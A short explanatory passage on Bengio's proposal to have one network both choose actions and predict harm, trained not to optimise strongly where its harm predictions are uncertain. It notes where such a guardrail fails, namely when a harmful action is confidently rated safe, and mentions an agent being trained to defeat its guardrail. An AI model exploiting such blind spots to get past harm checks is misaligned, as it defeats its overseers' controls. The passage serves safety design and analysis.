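Bengio proposes using the same network to choose actions and predict harm, and training it not to optimize strongly for results where its harm predictions are uncertain. Developers would control both the agent and the guardrail, so the agent would not be trained to defeat it. This should help when the network's harm predictions are uncertain, but it would not help when the network rates a harmful action as safe with high confidence.

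The agent would be goal-directed even if the Predictor inside it was not. Its safety, like any agent's, would depend on how well it followed its goals and how reliably the guardrail stopped it. Bengio said in April that this version might take years rather than months.
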